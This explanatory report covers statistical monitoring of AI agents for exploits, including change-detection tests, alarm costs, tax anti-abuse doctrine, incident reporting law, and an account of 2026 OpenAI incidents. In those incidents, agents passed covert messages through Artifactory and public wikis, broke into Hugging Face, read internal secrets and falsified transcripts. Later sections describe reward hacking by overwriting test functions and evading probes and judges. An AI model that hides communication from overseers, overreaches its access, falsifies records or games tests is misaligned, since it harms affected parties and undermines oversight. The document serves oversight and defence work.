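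Auditors should also spread the sample over time. Suppose an agent exploits a rule on one day in 30, as a trading system might on days when options expire. If the auditor picks ten days at random and reads 30 cases from each, she has a 67% chance of missing that day entirely. If she instead draws the 300 cases at random from the whole month, and every case on that day is an exploit, she will almost certainly find at least one.

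Auditors may reasonably want to look harder wherever they find something odd, but ordinary formulas don't allow for this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a method that lets auditors choose each case based on earlier results and stop whenever they like, while still limiting the chance of a false finding. Auditors could use this method to follow up leads and a separate random sample to estimate the overall rate.

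A low false-alarm rate is hard to verify. By the 3/n formula, the overseer needs about 3,300 honest cases with no false alarms to show that a monitor's rate is below 0.09%. In market surveillance, she may not know which cases are honest. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) evaluates a detector on dates from documented enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified, because they may include manipulation that nobody has proved. A flag on one of those days could therefore be a false alarm or a correct detection.

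### Adding up weak evidence

A single day's results may be too noisy to show an exploit that is obvious over several months. The *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence.

Suppose the support-desk company telephones one customer a day. Normally 42% of customers still have their problem, but under early closing the figure is 60%. The test then works as follows:

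1. Score each call by how much better the exploit explains it than normal work does: score = ln(chance of this result under the exploit / chance under normal work). An unsolved problem scores ln(0.60 / 0.42) = 0.36, and a solved one scores ln(0.40 / 0.58) = −0.37.
2. Add the score to the running total, but never let the total fall below zero: new total = max(0, old total + score).
3. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold set in advance.

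| Call | Result | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | −0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | Unsolved | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | Unsolved | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Solved | −0.37 | 0.35 |
| 5 | Unsolved | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 6 | Unsolved | 0.36 | 1.07 |

While the agent works normally, the score averages about −0.066 a call and the total stays near zero. Once the agent starts closing tickets early, the score averages about +0.065 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, 100 normal calls would bring the total down to about −6.6, and the exploit could then run for about 100 calls before the total got back to zero.

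In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a series whose average rose after 500 observations by a tenth of its usual random variation, a change impossible to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 observations after it occurred, but a threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### How long detection takes

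In 1971, the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out what this trade-off costs. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain, when false alarms are rare:

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The *information* is the average score per call once the exploit has begun, which is 0.065 in the example. Lorden proved that no test with equally rare false alarms can do much better in the worst case, taken over when the change happens and what came before it.

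Suppose the overseer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. If each day provides 0.05 units of information, the delay is 6.9 / 0.05, or about 138 days. With 0.5 units a day, it is about 14 days. The company could get roughly this improvement by phoning eight customers a day instead of one.

Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay by comparison. At 0.05 units a day, allowing only one false alarm per 10,000 days raises the delay from 138 days to 184. An overseer who finds her monitor too slow should therefore look for better evidence before lowering the threshold.

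The law is approximate and can be too pessimistic. For one call a day, it gives a threshold of 6.9 and a delay of about 106 days. Calculating the probabilities directly shows that a threshold of about 3.9 is enough to keep false alarms to about one per 1,000 days, which reduces the delay to about 50 days. The overseer can use the law for a first plan and then set the threshold by simulation.

*Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that monitors tuned to clock time can go wrong when an agent acts at a different pace. A cumulative-sum test avoids this fault because it counts observations, not days. But its false alarms become more frequent as the agent acts faster. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, a monitor that records one observation a day raises a false alarm once in almost three years, while one that records 100 a day raises one every ten days.

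### When nobody knows what the exploit looks like

To score a call, the company had to know that early closing leaves 60% of problems unsolved. It has no such figure for an unforeseen exploit, and a bad guess can cause serious problems.

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates*, measured how long detection takes when a test is designed for the wrong change. They simulated 20 quantities at once and designed a cumulative-sum test to detect a one-unit rise in all 20, then raised only some of them. For comparison, they ran a *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which does not need to know the change in advance. At every step, it considers each possible start time, finds the change that best fits the data since then, and scores the data as if that change had happened. They also tried a version that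 needs less computation because it updates its estimate one observation at a time. All the tests had about one false alarm per 10,000 observations, and the table shows their average delay in detecting the change.

| Quantities that rose | Test aimed at all 20 | General test | Cheaper general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 188.6 | 19.1 | 45.6 |
| 6 of 20 | 64.3 | 7.0 | 12.5 |
| 12 of 20 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

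The aimed test was as good as the general one when 12 quantities rose, but took almost ten times as long when only two did. It adds up all 20 quantities and subtracts 10 each time, so two raised quantities leave the average score at −8, and the total reaches the threshold only by chance. In another simulation, the aimed test was designed to detect a halving of the average, but the average was instead multiplied by ten. The aimed test missed this change, while the general test needed 2.4 observations to detect it.

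The general test's flexibility has two drawbacks. The test has many possible changes to fit, so it can flag a chance pattern as a change, and it may need a higher threshold and a little more time as a result. It also needs more computing because it has no simple running total, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). The version that needs less computing restores most of the simplicity, but when two quantities rose, it took more than twice as long as the full test to detect the change.

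Other versions assume even less. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023) estimates the whole pattern of the new behaviour from the data, and the delay in its simulations was close to the general test's. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) covers the case where the overseer doesn't know what normal behaviour looks like either. For 1,000 observations and a 5% chance of any false alarm, its formula gives a threshold of about 60, compared with 6.9 above. Part of that gap reflects the different limits on false alarms, and formulas made for proofs are usually cautious. Still, learning what is normal while also looking for a change clearly delays detection.

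All these tests work only if the exploit changes something the overseer measures. If calls to customers give the same results before and after the exploit begins, the information is zero and the test will detect it only by chance. A general test will also respond to harmless changes, such as a new product that brings in harder questions.

### Sequential tests on AI agents

Researchers have recently applied tests like these, which evaluate evidence as it arrives, to AI agents. Dubey built a monitor using only healthy runs, so it needs no examples of failure. A small program predicts what the agent's next step will look like, and a cumulative-sum test adds up the prediction errors. The test keeps separate totals for the text, the agent's uncertainty and its actions, so that averaging doesn't hide a change in one of them.

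The monitor did well on many of the failures that Dubey planted, such as getting stuck in a loop. On 1,882 records from another project, it ranked failed runs above healthy ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.745) but detected only 5% of failures at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Of those failures, 61% ended within three steps of starting, which left the test almost no evidence to add up. The monitor detected 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine steps.

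The detector also depended heavily on its baseline for normal behavior. After Dubey calibrated it on one language model and moved it to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked cases no better than chance. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Natural failures were harder to detect than planted ones, and the detector caught only one of three cases in which an agent had made up results. Most of the failures were malfunctions, so even the good results are weak evidence that it would detect loophole exploits, where the agent may work smoothly.

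*E-valuator* (2025) instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm during a run. Another model scores the agent after each step, and the test compares how likely those scores would be in a failed run and in a successful one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that, for a 5% limit, the alarm sounds when the scores are 20 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20, however long he plays.

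This test's guarantee on false alarms can fail if the overseer models successful runs inaccurately, whereas errors in her model of failed runs slow the test without raising the false-alarm rate. For an unforeseen exploit, she should therefore put most of her effort into describing honest work accurately.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test increases the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in a language model that grades another model's answers. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A test designed for continuous checking raised false alarms on about 3% and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes.

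### Weighing false alarms against delay

To decide whether to review a flagged case, the overseer can compare the cost of a needless review with the cost of a miss. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical company that checks drafts of replies to customers. A needless review costs $0.42 and a missed error costs $50, so a review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.42 / 50.42, or about 0.8%. At these costs, the monitor with 8% precision is worth using. It produces about 11 false alarms for every exploit it catches, and reviewing all 11 costs less than $5. If each false alarm cost $20, they would cost about $220, more than four times the $50 saved by catching the exploit. The paper's costs are assumptions, and its best combination of monitors changed when errors became more common.

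For a test that runs over time, the overseer weighs the cost of false alarms against the cost of delay:

average daily cost = cost of a false alarm / days between false alarms + chance that an exploit starts on a given day × cost of a day's delay × average delay

If the delay follows Lorden's law, the cheapest setting is:

days between false alarms = cost of a false alarm × information per day / (chance that an exploit starts × cost of a day's delay)

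Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000 in staff time, an exploit costs $1,000 a day, and a new exploit starts every 1,000 days on average. With 0.05 units of information a day, the best alarm threshold allows one false alarm every 5,000 × 0.05 / (0.001 × 1,000) = 250 days.

| Days between false alarms | Average delay | Daily cost of false alarms | Daily cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 days | $200 | $64 | $264 |
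| 250 | 110 days | $20 | $110 | $130 |
| 2,500 | 156 days | $2 | $156 | $158 |

The rate at which exploits start is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has a count of the unforeseen ones. A bad guess need not be disastrous, though. If the overseer thinks exploits are ten times rarer than they are, she chooses 2,500 days and her total losses are about a fifth higher than necessary. If she thinks they are ten times more common, she chooses 25 days and her losses are twice what they had to be. If the daily harm grows while the exploit runs, delay does more harm than the formula allows for, and she should accept more false alarms.

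Collecting better evidence saves more money than perfecting the threshold. With 0.5 units of information a day, the best setting is one false alarm every 2,500 days, the average delay falls to about 16 days, and the total cost falls from $130 a day to about $18. The company could therefore spend up to about $112 a day on extra calls to customers without losing money.

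## Acting on an alarm

An alarm is only a reason to examine a case. The overseer still has to keep the records, decide whether the agent defeated the rule's purpose, limit or stop it, repair the cause and report what happened. The order can change. If a limit is cheap and the possible harm is large, she should impose it before she has decided anything else:

limit at once if: chance that the flag is real × daily harm > daily cost of the limit

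Suppose an exploit would cost the support-desk company $1,000 a day, and having a person approve each closed ticket would cost $200 a day. If 30% of flags are real, the expected harm is $300 a day, so requiring approval is worthwhile. If only 8% are real, the expected harm is $80 a day, and the company should investigate before requiring approval.

### Keeping the records

The overseer should copy the evidence before anyone retrains or restarts the agent. She needs the version of the agent that was running, its inputs and actions, any chain of thought, the monitor's output, and the wording of the rule and the scoring formula as they stood that day. If the company retrains its support agent without saving a copy, nobody can replay a ticket to see whether the agent would have closed it early without the one-day target.

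The agent must not be able to alter these records. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers examined the transcripts. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI writes in its technical report that no falsification attempt that it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. An investigator could check by comparing the transcripts with a log that the agents could not write to, such as one kept by the network equipment.

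### Judging conduct that complies with the rule

Tax authorities have long experience of deciding whether conduct that follows the rules defeats their purpose. Since 2013, the UK has had a general anti-abuse rule for this. A court first asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. If it was, the arrangement is abusive when nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action under the tax provisions concerned. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

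- whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions
- whether the arrangement involves contrived or abnormal steps
- whether the arrangement aims to exploit a shortcoming in the provisions

The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers. If reasonable people could disagree about an arrangement, the taxpayer wins, even if the judge dislikes it. The tax authority must also get an independent panel's opinion before it applies the rule, and a court must consider it.

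The support-desk overseer could use the same three considerations. The company wanted problems solved, and closing tickets early leaves most of them unsolved. Closing a ticket before anyone knows whether the reply helped has little purpose except to raise the score, and it raises the score only because the measure counts closed tickets. Answering password resets first would pass, because it solves more problems as well as raising the score. As with the British panel, the decision should be made by somebody who is not responsible for the agent's score.

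The United States uses a different test. Its courts have long disregarded transactions that lack economic substance, and Congress put this doctrine into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax purpose for it. Expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

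### Testing a scheme found by an AI agent

Suppose a company tells an agent to maximise profit after tax, and the agent finds the trust-fund scheme that o1-preview devised for Blair-Stanek and colleagues. A larger version of the scheme gives the company an $8 million loss to set against other income, which saves $1.68 million in tax at a rate of 21%. The company expects the trades themselves to earn $20,000 after fees.

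The scheme fails the first part of the American test because the two sides of the straddle cancel out and barely change the company's wealth. If the doctrine applies, that failure is enough for the tax authority to win. The second part looks harder to apply because the agent can't reliably explain its purpose. But the expected profit is only about 1.2% of the tax saving, so it is weak evidence of any purpose apart from tax. The company could also run a saved copy of the agent with tax removed from its score. If the copy doesn't make the trades, they probably had no purpose apart from tax.

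This makes the test more useful for opaque optimisers than market rules that depend on a trader's intention. However, a court must first decide that the doctrine is relevant, and sometimes it isn't. A company may buy solar panels only because of a tax credit and expect no profit without it. Congress created the credit to encourage such purchases, so the company is using the law as intended.

### Rules, standards and uncertainty

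Critics object that people should be able to work out their tax before they act, and that a test based on purpose leaves them guessing what a court will think years later. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 study led to the British rule, shared this concern. He advised against a broad rule because it could discourage sensible tax planning, and recommended a narrow one aimed at abusive schemes.

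One reply is that most taxpayers are far from the boundary. Someone who builds a circular series of trades to produce an artificial loss has chosen to take a risk, and the double test gives her the benefit of any reasonable doubt. Precise rules also create uncertainty when the authorities keep amending them to close loopholes.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains when a rule costs less than a standard. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act, whereas a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that decision to a court afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to apply and makes it harder for people to find out what they may do. Suppose a precise rule costs $500,000 more to write than a standard and saves $20,000 in each case. The rule becomes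 cheaper after 25 cases, so lawmakers do better with a rule for common conduct and a standard for conduct that is rare or varied.

Courts must at first judge an unforeseen exploit by a standard, because nobody could have written a rule against it. If copies of the same model then use the exploit at hundreds of companies, lawmakers should write a rule. A rule is also easier to include in an agent's training, since a program can check whether a car obeys a speed limit but can't determine how a future court will apply a standard.

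A company that doesn't know what its agent has learned can't ask an adviser about it, which weakens the reply to the critics. A fair compromise would be to cancel the gain in every case but fine only companies that failed to test or monitor their agents properly.

### OpenAI's incidents of May to September 2026

The dates recorded for three incidents at OpenAI show in unusual detail how a company responds to alarms. The agents broke limits OpenAI had set rather than exploiting loopholes, but the company faced the same decisions about when to investigate, stop and report.

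In the first incident, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through Artifactory, an internal system that supplied them with software packages. In the second, agents with permission to read the web posted answers and advice on cheating to public sites, including DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. In the third, agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

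| Stage | Artifactory | DseWiki | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 May, first message | 24 May, first successful edit | 11 July, first intrusion |
| First signal and who noticed | About 26 May, an OpenAI team | 2 June, the wiki's moderator | By 16 July, Hugging Face |
| Recognition by OpenAI | 5 July, in part | Probably by 21 June | 20 July |
| Stop | 5 July, but misuse resumed on 8 July | 22 June, apart from edits on 1–2 July | Attack ended on 13 July; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
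| Public disclosure | August, by OpenAI | 4 September, by outside researchers and Reuters | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |

The dates for Artifactory and most of those for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's report. Those for DseWiki rely mainly on outside researchers' reconstruction of the edits, which Willison (2026) summarises in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. tbreak gives 24 May for the first successful edit and 11 May for the first attempts on related wikis. The starting dates are provisional because OpenAI found an unexpected file in Artifactory from 20 April, and one of the wiki researchers told Fortune (2026) that new findings pointed to activity before and after the period they first reported.

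### What OpenAI did after each alert

There were signs that agents were misusing Artifactory before the crash that Rogero mentions. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw an agent using it as a message board around 26 May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

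Artifactory failed late on 4 July. The next day, after finding that agents had gained administrator access, responders took the system offline and preserved its storage. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. The first signal had come two weeks after the first message, but another 40 days passed before responders recognised even part of the problem. A more sensitive monitor could have shortened the delay by at most two weeks.

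OpenAI blocked the routes it knew the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, and three days later they entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published its own account of the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. The attack had ended by the time anyone at OpenAI connected it with the company's own agents.

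The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging serious behaviour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

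OpenAI also states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about much of what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and the monitoring might do less well on a new one. OpenAI also found its newer model Astra harder to monitor.

The wiki case went to a different part of the company. In a statement on 5 September, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) largely as a research question. Researchers usually describe such behaviour in a later publication, whereas a security team has procedures for telling the people affected. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours its staff must escalate and who may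 stop a system. A company should decide this before an alarm, because a loophole exploit may look even less like a security incident than the wiki edits did.

### Where the accounts conflict

OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki activity. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) cites two people who said that officials had learned of it weeks before the article appeared on 4 September and kept it quiet. The wiki's records suggest an earlier date. Visits from OpenAI addresses on 21 June came just before the editing stopped, and the outside researchers infer that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, about 75 days passed between the discovery and its disclosure.

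OpenAI replies that the wiki incident resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such cases. A spokesperson also told Seetharaman and Satter that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. Four people told the same reporters that some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. The company says claims that its legal team discouraged an investigation are false.

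The Office of Representative Casar complains in a letter that OpenAI allowed evaluations to continue after the signals of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July. This is broadly right, although OpenAI's report implies a short break before 7 July. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asks how the company could have missed nearly 20,000 messages on public websites over several weeks. The full number is unknown. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the wiki activity, told Reuters that her group had counted credible signs of agents on 23 more sites and had "no idea how much is out there".

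The outside review of the Hugging Face attack can't settle these questions. OpenAI set its scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and left out the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. Their only compensation was free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they considered how their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. The researcher David Krueger said in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that reviewers who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

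### Repairing the cause

Patching a loophole can leave the mechanism behind it in place, and OpenAI's repairs in early July left the agents with the same reason to cheat. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The most direct fix is to change the measure. OpenAI could remove tasks that nobody can show to be solvable, or give credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less on one set of tasks when it could stop and ask for a human.

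Before choosing a repair, the overseer needs to know what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive if OpenAI is right, but if Wijk and colleagues are right, agents with impossible tasks would still have a reason to attack the scoring program.

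A second option is to restrict the system. OpenAI has cut back its research agents' network access and moved high-risk work into more isolated environments. In preliminary experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce attacks on outside systems more than a hundredfold compared with its research setup. Restrictions work quickly and limit the harm from exploits nobody has found. But they don't change what the agent has learned, and agents in all three incidents found routes that OpenAI had not anticipated. For the support agent, human approval of each closed ticket would be a good restriction while the company changes the measure.

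### Training on a monitor's verdicts

The developer can also use the monitor's flags in training by penalising flagged attempts or leaving them out. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested both methods on Qwen3-4B, a small model. In the programming tasks, the model earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Under the penalty method, a flagged attempt lost 3 points.

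If the monitor is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are random, the expected rewards are:

cheating = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest work = 0.5 + 3 × share of tasks solved − 0.1 × 3

The paper gives the result for a model that solves 35% of the tasks. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Share of tasks solved honestly | Honest work | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.67 | 0.80 |
| 35% | 1.25 | 0.80 |
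| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 |

On an impossible task, cheating earns more points than not cheating, even with a fairly accurate monitor. The penalty would have to exceed 3.75 points to reverse this. The calculation also helps explain why easier tasks reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every training run on the hardest set of tasks, where it initially solved 20%, but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set, where it initially solved 49%.

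Light penalties did not stop the cheating. With the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the score of a probe that read the model's activations, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers that the probe did not flag.

A real monitor's mistakes are not random. When a language model judged the code, 29% of cheats were followed by an explanation, compared with 5% without the judge. Such explanations made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheat. In three runs where the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second monitor out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay reliable, especially if it is another language model reading the same evidence.

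Leaving flagged attempts out of training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from changing its internal activity to evade probes. The model could still cheat in ways the probes had missed from the start. The method brought no benefit with language-model judges. The best combination of changes worked well in two other settings. It cut a medical assistant's tendency to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses by 22 to 23 percentage points. In biographies, a stronger judge with a lower threshold cut invented facts by 86 points, compared with only 9 points with a probe.

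The researchers conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. They used one small model without a chain of thought, and they knew every loophole in advance. For an unforeseen exploit, the developer would have to trust a monitor's verdicts on cases that are harder for her to check. She should usually change the measure first, and use the verdicts in training only when she can't change it.

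OpenAI plans to make wider use in training of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, and to expand its monitoring of chains of thought. If those reward models read the chains of thought, training with them could make the chains less informative, as Baker and colleagues warned.

### Telling the people affected

The overseer should first tell anyone who can limit the damage. OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to its developer on 6 July, and told Hugging Face of its agents' likely involvement on the day it found the connection. But Helmut Leitner, who provides space and software for six of the affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. His moderators had been deleting the agents' messages as spam since 2 June, without knowing where they came from.

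When a system exploits a loophole, the people affected may be competitors, taxpayers or customers whose problems were not solved. The company should also tell whoever wrote the rule, since other systems may be using the same loophole.

### What the law requires

Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly require a report when there is harm or danger. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The California and New York laws also cover the largest models.

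| Law | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
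| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same kinds of incident as California | 72 hours |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if a model uses it to undermine its developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

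Article 55 sets no number of days, although Nolan attributes deadlines of two and 15 days to it. The deadlines for these models come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. The code allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack could fall under the five-day deadline. The code sets no deadline for an event like the wiki incident, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but has not confirmed when.

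Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. He seems right about the wiki. It is less clear that he is right about the Hugging Face attack, because the agents tried to falsify their own records during a test that was not designed to provoke deception. A regulator would still have to show that this attempt demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

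A compliant exploit would seldom trigger any of these duties. Early closing does not injure anyone or damage property, even if it leaves thousands of customers without help. Pricing software that learns to keep prices high could cost customers more than $1 billion, but overcharging is not property damage in the ordinary sense. In Europe, an exploit might count if it led to unlawful discrimination, because that could breach a duty protecting fundamental rights. The company would then have to report the discrimination, whether or not the agent had exploited a loophole.

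Legislators could add a requirement that companies report any confirmed case in which an agent raised its official score while a held-out measure of the rule's purpose fell. They would need to set a minimum difference between the two measures, or regulators would receive thousands of trivial reports. They would also have to protect companies that report early from automatic penalties. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty by not measuring the purpose.
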